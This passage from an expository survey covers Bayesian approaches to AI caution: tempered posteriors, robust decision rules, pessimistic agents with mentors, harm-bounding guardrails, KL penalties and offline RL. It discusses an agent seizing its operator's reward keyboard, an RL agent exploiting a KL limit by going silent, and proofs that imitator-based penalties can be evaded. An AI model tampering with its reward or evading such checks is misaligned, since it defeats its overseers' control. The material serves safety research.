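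Someone still has to decide what counts as good performance. Lee and colleagues offer one score for predicting new observations and another for estimating the best-fitting parameters, and the two can lead to different rates. Their prediction score, unlike SafeBayes, evaluates the averaged prediction. In the coin example, it would select a rate close to 0, which keeps the posterior near an even split and the predicted probability of heads near 0.5. In the regression experiments, however, a score based on averaged predictions was the one that failed. The right score therefore depends on whether the agent will act on the averaged prediction or needs to find one good hypothesis, and on how it will measure its errors.

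Zafar and Nicholls (2024) propose another rule, which uses a predictive check. The agent fits its model, simulates new data from it, and tests whether the real data look unusual in comparison. It then uses the smallest η that passes. Le (2026) proves in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* that in some standard cases this check contains no information about η.

In linear regression with normal noise of known variance and a flat prior on the coefficients, changing η widens or narrows the posterior but leaves its centre at the ordinary least-squares estimate. The check compares the errors of the real data around that centre with the noise in the simulated data. Neither depends on η, so either every rate passes or every rate fails. If the noise variance is unknown and has a standard uninformative prior, the result depends on η but no longer on the data, so one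 can calculate which rate the rule will pick before collecting any data.

In this second case, the rule usually picks the smallest rate on the list. When that rate was 0.1, Le found that intervals meant to contain 90% of new observations contained 97% to 99% of them, and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as the intervals from η = 1 or from a rate chosen with held-out data. The designer's list therefore set the level of caution, although the rule appeared to learn it from the data. Le does not claim that the check fails everywhere. The exact result does not hold with informative priors, and it does not apply to the more complex language model for which Zafar and Nicholls reported good results.

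*Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (Labarthe, 2026) provides evidence from real data. Latent space models place the members of a network on a surface and assume that closer members are more likely to be linked. Real networks break this assumption. For example, a popular member may have many friends who do not know one another, but the model would have to place them all close to that member and therefore close to each other.

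Labarthe tested rates from 0.1 to 1, in steps of 0.1, on six real networks, including networks of dolphins, windsurfers and the characters in *Les Misérables*. The best rate was between 0.1 and 0.3 for all six networks and all three kinds of surface. On a flat surface, choosing the rate this way reduced the average logarithmic loss by 15.6% and the squared error by 11.6%. Most of the gain came from avoiding confident, wrong predictions, though predictions for easy cases became slightly worse.

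This is good evidence that standard posteriors are overconfident in models of this kind, though some details are less certain. In many cases the best rate was 0.1, the lowest on the list, so a lower one might have done better. Some runs also showed signs of not having converged. A best rate below 1 does not by itself prove that a model is wrong. In one of Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, SafeBayes usually chose 1/2 or 1/4 even though both the model and the prior were correct, but this made little difference to the predictions.

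Jewson describes the field as new and fast-moving, with several competing ways to set the rate. Some are designed to produce intervals that contain the best-fitting parameter as often as their stated level implies. Standard Bayesian intervals generally fail to do this when the model is misspecified. A single rate usually cannot correct the intervals for all of a model's parameters at once.

### A penalty for doubt about the models

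Economists have proposed changing the decision rule instead of the posterior. Hansen and Sargent observe in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* that maximizing expected utility assumes full confidence in both the prior and the models. They want a decision-maker who uses a model while suspecting it is wrong in some unknown way.

For a model with probabilities p, their decision-maker evaluates each action as if an opponent could replace p with other probabilities q, but had to pay for moving away from p. The value of an action is

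min over q of {average U under q + ξ · KL(q, p)} = −ξ · ln(average of exp(−U/ξ) under p).

The number ξ measures confidence in the model. When it is very large, the opponent can change almost nothing, and the decision-maker maximizes expected utility. When it is small, the opponent can make bad outcomes much more likely.

Suppose an agent with linear utility can bet any amount on heads at even odds, and its model gives heads a probability of 0.8. If it trusts the model completely, it bets everything. If it doubts the model, the formula gives a best stake of ξ · ln 2, which is $69 if ξ is $100 and $693 if ξ is $1,000. At that stake the opponent's probability of heads is 0.5, so betting more no longer looks worthwhile.

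The right-hand side of the formula ranks actions the same way as the investor's exponential utility in an earlier example, with g = 1/ξ. Doubt about a model therefore affects this agent's choices exactly as extra risk aversion would, and ξ sets how cautious the agent is. The axioms behind the rule do not determine the value of ξ.

Hansen and Sargent add a separate parameter for doubt about how much probability to assign each model. Using the same value for both kinds of doubt simplifies the calculation, although they find this too restrictive for many problems. With a common value of $100, the coin agent that has seen 55 heads will risk at most about $925, instead of $1 million, to win $1 on the next 1,000 tosses. At $10, it will risk about $115. An agent that knew the coin was fair would risk about 95 cents. The penalty greatly limits the possible loss, but it does not correct the agent's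 starting odds of a million to one.

ξ differs from a learning rate mainly in what the designer can learn about it from data. Hansen and Sargent assume in their model of repeated decisions that an agent cannot learn how its models are wrong, because future errors may differ from past ones. If so, the designer cannot use past performance to choose ξ.

### Is the model class to blame?

A defender of the Bayesian claim can reply that these failures come from the model class and not from Bayesian reasoning. The coin agent went wrong because its model excluded the possibility of a fair coin. If its designer had given that possibility a prior probability of just 1 in 1,000, the posterior probability of a fair coin after 55 heads and 45 tails would be 99.99%, and the agent would refuse the million-dollar bet. No learning rate or doubt parameter works as well. Yang and Zhu mention this position,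 which attributes the polarized posteriors to "user error".

This is the right response whenever the designer can name the missing hypothesis, but that is often harder than it was for the coin. For evolutionary trees, the closest equivalent is giving some prior probability to a "star" tree, in which all the species separate at the same moment. Yang and Zhu say that such trees may be biologically implausible, and that including them makes the posterior extremely sensitive to the prior. They add that biologists have spent three decades improving their models of DNA change, so the problem is not simply carelessness.

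Another option is to add every intermediate hypothesis. An agent that allows any probability of heads between 0.2 and 0.8 soon learns that the coin is roughly fair. But Grünwald and van Ommen explain that this is not enough in larger problems, where the agent generally has to include every mixture of its hypotheses to learn as fast as it would with a correct model. In regression with normal noise, it would have to allow the noise to follow any mixture of any number of normal distributions, which they consider impractical.

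Very flexible models reduce the problem but don't remove it. Jewson says that they can be harder to compute and interpret, and that even very complex models may be misspecified. Hansen and Sargent add that when there are infinitely many dimensions of possibilities, any prior must put all of its probability on a topologically small set, so even a broad prior excludes some possibilities.

The defender can also recommend checking the model. If the probability of heads were 0.8, 100 tosses would give about 80 heads, with a standard deviation of 4. The observed 55 is more than six standard deviations from that, and almost nine from what the 0.2 hypothesis predicts. The data that made the agent confident therefore show that both hypotheses are wrong. Bayes' rule does not use this information, because it only compares the hypotheses with each other. A designer could make the agent return to a safe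 default whenever all of its hypotheses fit badly. Many statisticians would consider this check part of good Bayesian practice, but the designer has to decide how bad a fit should trigger it, and a stricter limit makes the agent more cautious.

An agent with a limited model class therefore cannot rely on its posterior alone to make it careful. The defender is right about where the error lies, but the agent still acts on the error until somebody corrects it. Held-out data are probably the best substitute for a caution setting, because the designer chooses how to measure errors and the data then determine how quickly the agent should learn. This works only for errors that show up in the data. If the farm program predicts its past harvests badly, a lower learning rate will make it less confident. But if a seed produces two good harvests before exhausting the soil, those harvests will not lead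 the program to lower its learning rate.

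## Agents that plan for the worst plausible model

A learning rate that fits past data well cannot protect an agent from a danger that has never occurred. Cohen and Hutter designed their pessimistic agent for such dangers. It keeps a full Bayesian posterior over models of the world, but plans for the worst model it considers plausible instead of averaging over all of them. A number β between 0 and 1 determines how many models count as plausible.

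### How the agent chooses

At each step, the agent collects its models in order of posterior probability, highest first, until their total probability exceeds β. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case value across these models, much as the Lavaland robot did across its samples.

Suppose the farm program has three models of a new seed.

| Model | Posterior probability | New seed earns | Old seed earns |
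|---|---|---|---|
| The new seed suits the soil | 0.90 | 1 | 0.6 |
| It suits the soil but ripens late | 0.08 | 1 | 0.6 |
| It ruins the soil | 0.02 | 0 | 0.6 |

The new seed earns 0.98 on average, so a program that maximizes expected reward sows it. A pessimistic program with β = 0.95 does the same, because the two harmless models already have a combined posterior probability of 0.98. With β = 0.985, the program must also include the model in which the soil is ruined, so the new seed's lowest value is 0 and the program keeps the old seed.

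The program's caution still responds to evidence. If a neighbour's harvests lower the probability of ruin to 0.01, the harmless models make up 0.99 of the posterior, which is enough for the program with β = 0.985 to sow the new seed. The program takes the probability of each danger on each field from the posterior, and β sets how low that probability must be before the program ignores the danger.

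Unlike an average, this cut-off does not depend on the stakes. With β = 0.985, the pessimistic program rejects a 2% risk of ruin even if the old seed earns only 0.01 instead of 0.6. It ignores a 1% risk, which can make it bolder than a program that maximizes expected reward. Suppose the risk is 1% and the old seed earns 0.995. The new seed earns 0.99 on average, so the program that maximizes expected reward keeps the old one, but the pessimistic program values the new seed at 1 and sows it.

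The set also depends on how the designer divides the possibilities into models. Suppose the designer replaces the late-ripening model with eight versions, each with a different ripening date and a probability of 0.01. The ruined-soil model now ranks second, so even a program with β = 0.95 includes it and keeps the old seed, although the averages are the same as before.

### The mentor and the guarantees

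A pessimistic agent avoids trying new things, so Cohen and Hutter let it leave exploration to a mentor, as Mentee does. The agent has a second posterior, over policies the mentor might be following. At each step, it draws a world model and a mentor policy at random and calculates what it would earn if the mentor followed that policy in that world. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is 0.

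With β = 0.985, the program's worst-case value is 0.6. Suppose the program assigns equal probability to the mentor sowing either seed, and the margin is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 2. If the program draws a mentor who sows the new seed and a world where that is harmless, the mentor's expected value is 1, and the program defers if the margin is below 0.4. Overall, it defers about 10% of the time.

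Cohen and Hutter assume that the true world is among the agent's models, that the mentor's policy is among its models of the mentor, and that the rewards it actually receives never fall below some positive minimum. They then prove three results:

- Corollary 6: in the limit, the agent's policy earns at least as much as the mentor's, with probability 1.
- Corollary 7: the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero, with probability 1.
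- Theorem 11: for any event that a computer can recognize within certain limits on time and memory, the probability that the agent ever causes it for the first time, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most (1 − β)/(c · w).

Here w is the prior probability of the true model, and c depends on the event. Some copy of the true model behaves identically until the event happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Its prior probability is c times w. As with Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, no experience before the event can distinguish the two models, so the copy's probability stays at c times the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the copy in its set. Causing the event then has a worst-case value of 0, so the agent either does something else or defers.

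The designer does not have to describe the event in advance, so the theorem covers unforeseen catastrophes. It also covers unprecedented events that are harmless or good, such as the first use of a better plough. One commenter on Cohen's post about the agent remarks that even an extreme emergency could not make it take extreme action.

As β approaches 1, the agent becomes almost certain never to do anything the mentor would never do. But it can still favor some of the mentor's actions more than the mentor does. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, choosing heads earns 1, choosing tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. Whatever β is, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

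### Why add pessimism to a posterior?

The agent's posterior already represents its uncertainty, and Armstrong argued that an agent that averages over models properly does not need to plan for the worst one. Cohen and Hutter answer informally that a Bayesian agent may want to test a dangerous hypothesis because the result would be informative.

Suppose an operator enters an agent's reward at a keyboard. Two hypotheses fit all the agent's experience equally well. Under the first, its reward depends on how satisfied the operator is, and under the second, only on which keys someone presses. Honest work earns 0.8 a step under both. Seizing the keyboard earns 1 a step if only the keys matter. If satisfaction matters, it earns 0, and the agent can then go back to honest work.

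Suppose the two hypotheses are equally probable, the discount factor is 0.9, and values are scaled so that earning 1 at every step is worth 1. Seizing the keyboard is then worth 1 under one hypothesis and 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 under the other. The average is 0.86, so an agent that maximizes expected reward tries it. A pessimistic agent that considers both hypotheses uses the lower value, 0.72, and continues to work honestly.

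A Bayesian can reply that the agent should not expect the operator to forgive a failed attempt to seize the keyboard. If failure loses the agent all future reward, the average reward for trying falls to 0.5, and the averaging agent works honestly too. But this keeps the agent honest only while it is unsure enough about which hypothesis is true. If it is 90% confident that only the keys matter, the average is 0.9 and it seizes the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 and the same confidence still considers both hypotheses, so it does not seize the keyboard.

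### How high β has to be

The guarantee against unprecedented events requires a β extremely close to 1. Suppose the copy of the true model takes 20 more bits to describe than the original, and each extra bit halves the prior. Then c is about one in a million. If w is 0.001 and the designer wants at most a 1% chance that the agent causes the event, 1 − β must be at most about one in a hundred billion.

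Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor make decisions for a long period before the agent takes over can raise w, the probability of the true model. If w rises to 0.5, 1 − β can be about five in a billion. The agent then has to plan for a set of models that covers all but five billionths of its posterior, and some of those models will probably predict disaster for almost any new action.

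In his post, Cohen accepts that a more pessimistic agent would need more observations before it started acting. He says it is unclear how useful the agent would be at a β high enough for people to trust its safety, and that it might never become much more capable than a human. The paper gives a more optimistic view of an agent with β = 0.99, arguing that it could exploit patterns that are 99% likely to be real but that people often overlook. This is plausible, but with β = 0.99 and w = 0.5, the upper bound on the probability in the example is about 20,000, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1. Cohen thinks a much lower β would be enough to keep the agent away from the keyboard, though he has only the informal argument for this.

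The results on matching the mentor and asking less often hold only in the limit, so they don't show how long the agent would take to do either. Nobody could run the agent exactly, except with a very simple set of models.

All of this also depends on the true world being in the model class. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the coin agent had odds of about a million to one in favour of its 0.8 hypothesis. A pessimistic version with β = 0.99 would consider only that hypothesis and risk even more on heads than the averaging agent did. With β = 0.9999999, it would consider both hypotheses and refuse the bet. But after 10,000 tosses with a typical imbalance, β would need about 60 nines for the agent to do the same.

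### A bound on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply similar reasoning to a guardrail, a program that blocks an agent's proposed action if the estimated probability of harm exceeds a threshold C. They compare averaging over hypotheses to a vote in a committee where one unknown member has the correct theory. If that member predicts harm and the others don't, the committee may approve a harmful action. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate from any member never underestimates the harm, but that estimate may come from a member whose theory is far-fetched.

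Their compromise is to take the highest estimate among only the plausible theories. They rank theories by posterior probability and keep a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. A smaller α keeps more theories. This selection rule comes from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021).

In the farm example, the late-ripening model has 0.08/0.98, or about 8%, of the combined probability of itself and the models ranked above it. The model in which the new seed ruins the soil has 2%. With α = 0.05, the guardrail excludes the soil-ruining model and estimates the probability of harm at 0. With α = 0.01, it includes that model and the estimate is 1. The posterior average is 0.02, so the guardrail's estimate can be lower or higher than the average, depending on α.

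Proposition 4.5 gives the condition under which the bound holds. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ the highest P(harm) among the plausible theories,

for every action and at every time. This holds because the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior. The chance that it ever falls below δ times the prior is at most δ. The data do not have to be independent, which matters because an agent's actions affect what it observes.

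The same fact gives a guarantee for the average. If the true theory has a prior probability of 1/1,024 and the designer wants 95% confidence that the true risk is at most 10%, blocking every action whose average risk is above 0.1 × 0.05/1,024, or about 0.000005, is enough. That would also block many harmless actions. The bound from the plausible set is usually much tighter, but it too depends on the prior probability of the true theory, which is unknown.

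The worst-case rule is most useful when data cannot separate two theories. Suppose the farm program has learned from a soil sensor what counts as harm. One theory counts damage to the soil as harm, and another counts only a bad sensor reading. As long as the sensor works, both theories fit the data equally well, so their relative probabilities stay the same. If the sensor theory has a probability of 0.95, a plan to cover the sensor and exhaust the soil has an average risk of 0.05, and a guardrail that uses this average with C = 0.1 allows it. With α = 0.01, the worst-case rule includes both theories, so the estimated risk is 1 and the guardrail blocks the plan.

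### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. If a reward is too high, the machine explodes, so the agent's goal of earning reward conflicts with safety. The agent starts with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible lists. Each episode lasts up to 25 pulls, but ends early if the machine explodes or the guardrail blocks every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes.

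With α near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but got little reward. With α near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked an arm, and explosions were frequent. With α in between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the posterior average, sometimes with more reward and fewer explosions and sometimes with less reward and more explosions. With the averaging guardrail, the agent caused no explosions when C was small but many when C was larger.

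Proposition 4.5 guarantees 95% reliability in this test only if α is below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Even at larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theory guarantees, but mostly for arms that were not very dangerous. For arms with a true explosion risk of 50%, a large α usually led the guardrail to underestimate the risk.

Even a guardrail that knew the hidden list allowed many explosions at C = 0.1. If every pull has a 10% risk, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 93%. To keep that chance below 5%, a designer would have to set C to about 0.002. An averaging guardrail therefore also needs a caution setting, C, and the worst-case version needs both C and α.

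The test favours the average because the agent's prior and models are correct in the test, so it is a poor guide to what happens when they are wrong. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds hold only if the true theory has a positive prior probability. They also list overcaution as an open problem, since some simple theories that fit any amount of data may treat harmless actions as harmful. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes that more computing power will bring the estimates closer to the true posterior, so that safety could improve as AI systems become more powerful. That would reduce calculation errors but would not correct a bad prior.

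A later design relies on the Bayesian posterior instead of a worst plausible theory. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a system that learns to approximate the posterior and withholds an answer if giving it would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. For example, raising the risk from 0.1% to 0.5% increases the log-odds by about 1.6, so a threshold of 1 would block the answer and a threshold of 2 would allow it. They define safety relative to the posterior, and accept that the posterior may be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior.

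### Penalties for departing from a Bayesian imitator

Another way to make an agent conservative is to penalize it for behaving differently from a trusted person. Chatbot developers do something similar when they train a language model by reinforcement learning and penalize its KL divergence from the original model, which had learned to predict human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a penalty can fail if it compares the agent with a Bayesian imitator, which predicts the trusted person's actions from a posterior.

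An agent that always takes an action to which the reference gives probability p incurs a penalty of ln(1/p). If the reference is the trusted person and that person would never take the action, the penalty is infinite. But if the reference is an imitator that has not seen the person in a similar situation, it cannot rule the action out. If it gives the action a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is only 6.9. The wider the imitator's posterior, the more freedom the agent has, so uncertainty makes this agent less cautious in unfamiliar situations.

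Their Theorem 1 shows that the agent's penalty for pursuing its own goal may be small. For every model of the trusted person, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event, then predicts that the person will pursue the agent's goal. If the goal and the event are simple, this second model needs only a slightly longer program, so it keeps a non-negligible share of the posterior until the event happens. With 20 extra bits, the share is about one in a million, and the agent can switch to pursuing its goal for a total penalty of about 14. The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it continues, because the imitator learns to predict the new behaviour.

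More training data hardly helps. It rules out events that have already happened, but the agent can wait for a simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Another experiment also looked for this effect in a real language model, Mixtral. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned more reward when the student's replies had a more positive tone. Its total KL divergence from the original model was limited to 10 or 20 over a whole episode. The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. It used much of its KL limit early on, after which staying silent added little divergence. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the original model's to the agent's in 84.7%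 of cases when the limit was 10, and in 88.7% when it was 20.

A limit of 10 allows behaviour to which the reference model gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence. The researchers do not claim to have confirmed the theorem, since Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian imitator. The experiment is still fair evidence that an agent can exploit simple behaviour that its reference model considers unlikely but possible.

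The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which uses α to select plausible models of its trusted mentor and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of those models. Suppose the farm program assigns probability 0.7 to a model in which its mentor sows the new seed 40% of the time, and 0.3 to one in which the mentor never sows it. An ordinary imitator gives the new seed a probability of 0.28, so the penalty for always choosing it is about 1.3. With α = 0.1, the pessimistic imitator considers both models, gives the new seed a probability of 0 and the old one 0.6, and asks for help the remaining 40% of the time. The penalty for always choosing the new seed is then infinite. With α = 0.4, it considers only the more probable model and the penalty falls to 0.9, even if the mentor would never sow the new seed.

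If the plausible set includes the true model of the trusted person, an agent that stays within a given KL limit of the pessimistic imitator also stays within that limit of the person. For this to hold with probability at least 1 − δ, α has to be below δ times the true model's prior probability, as with the harm bound. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues think an ensemble of models might be a step towards doing so, but they hesitate to use one where catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

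## Learning a policy from fixed data without a penalty for uncertainty

Unlike Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which could ask a mentor for help, an offline reinforcement learning agent must learn a policy only from fixed records, such as logs of people driving, before it acts. Most methods penalize the agent for actions that the records do not cover, and someone has to choose the size of the penalty. Offline learning therefore directly tests whether an agent that maximizes its average reward over a posterior can do without such a penalty.

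### Why most methods use a penalty

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimated value tends to pick one it has overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is about 1.5 on average, so the agent expects 1.5 and gets 0. Trying the action would soon reveal the mistake, but an offline agent can't do that. It also uses the inflated estimate to value the earlier states that lead to this choice, which spreads the error.

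The usual remedy subtracts a penalty each time the agent updates its estimates:

Q(s, a) ← r − λ · U(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′).

Here Q(s, a) is the estimated value of taking action a in state s, r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, s′. U measures the agent's uncertainty, often by how much the predictions of an ensemble of models differ, and λ is the weight on the penalty.

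Ni and colleagues derive a penalty of this kind from worst-case planning. As in Hansen and Sargent's rule, an opponent can change the model but is penalized α per unit of KL divergence. The value of the next state then becomes approximately its mean minus 1/(2α) times its variance. The weight on the variance therefore reflects how wrong the designer thinks the model could be, and the records don't contain that information. In practice, researchers usually tune the weight, along with the number of steps the agent plans ahead.

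### Averaging over possible environments

Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, proposed a Bayesian alternative. The records D and a prior give a posterior over environments M, and the agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

E[J_M(π)], averaged over M drawn from P(M | D),

where J_M(π) is the total reward that π earns in environment M. The agent is in the same position as someone who is placed in an environment drawn from the posterior without being told which one. What it sees after it starts acting is evidence about where it is, so the best policy generally needs a memory. Most offline methods produce policies that look only at the current state.

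One of their examples is a driver whose records cover the main road well and a side street poorly. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes. The side street takes 15 minutes if it is clear and 60 if it is blocked, and the driver thinks these equally likely. Committing to the side street takes 37.5 minutes on average, so a driver who could not turn back would take the main road. But if the driver can see after 2 minutes whether the street is blocked and turn back, the whole trip takes 34 minutes when it is blocked, and trying the side street takes 24.5 minutes on average.

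A driver who knew that the side street always took 37.5 minutes would never try it. Uncertainty makes the side street worth trying because the driver can find out which case is true and adjust. A large enough uncertainty penalty would keep the driver on the main road.

Ghosh and colleagues prove that in some problems the best policy without memory does far worse than the best policy with memory. Their example is a room with four doors, three of them locked. A picture shows which door is open, but the agent may misread it. If it does, an agent without memory tries the same locked door forever, however cautious it is, while an agent with memory tries another door.

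Their algorithm, APE-V, keeps an ensemble of value estimates and gives more weight to those that best predict what the agent has seen so far in the episode. In the locked room, it often succeeded even when only one member of the ensemble had classified the picture correctly. After training on records from 200 mazes, it succeeded in new mazes 31% of the time, compared with 23% for a conservative version. With 1,000 training mazes, the figures were 79% and 75%, a difference about as large as the margin of error. Ghosh and colleagues found only minor gains on a standard set of robot tasks, which they attribute to the records leaving few distinct possibilities.

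These results are clearer evidence for memory than for dropping conservatism. Ni and colleagues point out that APE-V is still conservative, because it trains each of its value estimates with a method that takes the minimum over several predictions.

### The unseen arm

Ni and colleagues removed the penalty in an algorithm called NEUBAY (for "neutral Bayesian"), which they presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference. They first tested the idea on the two-option problem mentioned earlier, in which an ensemble disagreed far more about the unrecorded option. The options are the arms of a slot machine. The recorded arm pays 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the agent gets 100 pulls.

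With a large penalty, the agent pulls the recorded arm every time. Without one, it tries the unseen arm for a while and then commits to whichever arm looks better. Suppose it makes ten trial pulls, enough to tell which arm is better. If the unseen arm gives a reward 20% of the time, the trial reduces the agent's total reward from 50 to 47. If it gives a reward 80% of the time, the total rises from 50 to 80.

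The strongest Bayesian claim was that an agent would be cautious where data are scarce. This agent instead tries the unseen arm, and it is right to, because a few pulls of a bad arm lose little reward. If both payout rates are equally likely, trying the unseen arm earns 63.5 on average.

The calculation changes if the unseen arm can do lasting harm. Suppose the first pull might break the machine, after which the agent earns nothing. The agent should try the arm only if the probability of a breakage is below about 21%. But records of the other arm contain no breakages, so models trained on them may give this danger almost no probability. NEUBAY avoids this problem for one kind of danger, because Ni and colleagues assume that the agent is given the rule that ends an episode early.

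### How NEUBAY works

To train an agent for more complicated tasks, NEUBAY goes through the following steps:

1. Train 100 neural networks on the records to predict the next state and reward, and treat them as equally likely models of the world.
2. Draw one network, and a moment from the records together with everything that happened earlier in that episode.
3. Let the policy act from that moment in the world that the network predicts. Stop when the episode ends or when the 100 networks disagree too much about a step.
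4. Update the policy on a mixture of recorded and imagined experience, then go back to step 2.

The policy is a neural network with a memory that can span a whole episode of up to 1,000 steps. Each imagined episode uses one model throughout. The policy isn't told which model it is, but it can learn to infer this from what happens. If the model changed at every step, the policy could learn nothing about later steps from earlier ones. After training, the policy's parameters stay fixed, and it adapts only through its memory.

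NEUBAY has no penalty, so it uses long imagined episodes to prevent overestimation. When an imagined episode stops after H steps, the agent adds up the predicted rewards, then adds its own estimate of all later rewards. Discounting multiplies this estimate, and any error in it, by γ^H. With γ = 0.99, an overestimate of 100 adds 95 to the total after 5 steps, 53 after 64 steps and 0.6 after 512. Earlier methods often stopped after 1 to 20 steps because small errors in the model accumulate. NEUBAY routinely plans 64 to 512 steps ahead. To make this possible, Ni and colleagues normalize each network's internal signals, which limits how far a predicted state can move in one step.

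### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on simulated robots that walk, handle objects or navigate mazes. Scores are scaled so that a random policy typically gets about 0 and an expert about 100. The table compares NEUBAY's average score with that of the best competing method they list, which was conservative in every case. For the object-handling and maze tasks, that method is the best of those that, like NEUBAY, learn a model of the world.

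| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL benchmark | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| Walking and running, NeoRL benchmark | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| Handling objects with a robot arm | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 (MoMo) |
| Mazes | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY had a lower average in all four groups, though it achieved the best mean score yet reported on 7 of the 33 datasets. Three of these improvements were statistically significant. Ni and colleagues describe it as competitive with leading conservative methods, which is fair for the first group but not for the mazes.

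NEUBAY's results depended heavily on the data. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets, such as records of a robot moving at random. Among medium-quality datasets, it was one of the best methods on 5 of the 7 that covered a moderate range of behaviour, but on only 3 of the 15 that covered a narrow range. On one of those 15, from a hopping robot, it scored 54.2, while the best method scored 110.8.

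The pattern on low-quality data fits the slot machine example. If the records contain few good actions, an agent that stays close to them cannot do well, so it has more to gain from trying something else. The failures on narrow data are harder to interpret. Ni and colleagues suspect that the ensemble approximates the posterior poorly on such data. A Bayesian can reasonably blame the approximation rather than Bayesian decision theory, but designers have no exact posterior to use instead.

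Memory also mattered less than the theory might suggest. Without it, the D4RL average fell only from 80.1 to 75.8, and the NeoRL average rose from 64.7 to 66.8. Much of the success on walking tasks therefore seems to come from better models and longer planning, and only a little from adapting during an episode. Memory mattered far more on the four mazes where NEUBAY scored above zero. Removing it there lowered the average from 43.2 to 1.3.

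### What the designers still had to choose

NEUBAY has no λ, but it needs a cut-off for ending an imagined episode when its networks disagree too much. Ni and colleagues express this cut-off as a fraction, ζ, of the recorded steps. With ζ = 0.9, the episode ends when the networks disagree more than they do on 90% of recorded steps. With ζ = 1.0, it ends when they disagree more than on any recorded step.

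| Cut-off ζ | D4RL walking average | NeoRL walking average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.999 | 69.6 | 58.8 |
| 0.99 | 45.1 | 36.3 |
| 0.9 | 22.5 | 16.7 |

Lowering the cut-off ζ makes the agent perform much worse, although it seems more careful because the agent trusts its models less. A lower cut-off shortens imagined episodes, so the agent relies more on its own inflated estimates. Ni and colleagues kept ζ at 1.0 for every dataset in their main results, so a designer could use that value as a default without further tuning.

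The cut-off also moves NEUBAY away from pure Bayesian averaging. Ni and colleagues did not use a cut-off for the slot machine. A cut-off at ζ = 1.0 would have ended an imagined episode as soon as the agent pulled the unseen arm, because the models' predictions for that arm differed so much. The agent would then have had to rely on its value estimate instead of seeing what it could gain from further pulls.

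Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to 20 also lowered the D4RL average from 80.1 to 71.6, and reducing it to 5 lowered the average to 65.9. How the networks differ where there are no records depends on their design and training, so these choices largely take the place of an explicit prior over worlds.

Ni and colleagues tuned two other settings separately for each dataset: the learning rate of the part of the policy that summarizes the past, and the share of recorded experience in the training mixture. Both partly serve the same purpose as λ, because they affect how much the agent relies on imagined experience. A lower learning rate helps curb overestimation, and Ni and colleagues describe a large share of recorded experience as a softened form of regularization that limits trust in the model.

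The researchers chose the settings by running the trained policies in the true environment and reporting the best results. This is common practice, and the competing methods were tuned the same way, so the comparison is reasonably fair. But it is a serious objection to the claim that such an agent needs no tuning, because the main restriction of offline learning is that the designer can't try out many policies in the real environment. Ni and colleagues suggest choosing the settings by performance under the learned posterior instead, which would avoid this problem but would depend on the posterior being good.

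They also tested NEUBAY with an added penalty for uncertainty. They divided the networks' disagreement by its average over the records, so that a given penalty weight λ would have roughly the same effect on each dataset.

| λ | D4RL walking average | NeoRL walking average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 |
| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 |

No single penalty helped much on average, and large ones clearly hurt performance. In the mazes, even λ = 0.04 reduced the average on the four non-zero tasks from 43.2 to 5.0. But the right penalty raised the hopping robot's score from 54.2 to 105.8 and the score on a pen-handling task from 20.8 to 35.9. Each of these tasks needed a different λ. These results are good evidence both that a penalty shouldn't be the default and that the ensemble does not always produce the right amount of caution. Ni and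 colleagues say that designers can bring penalties back where safety is critical.

### Policies that go on learning

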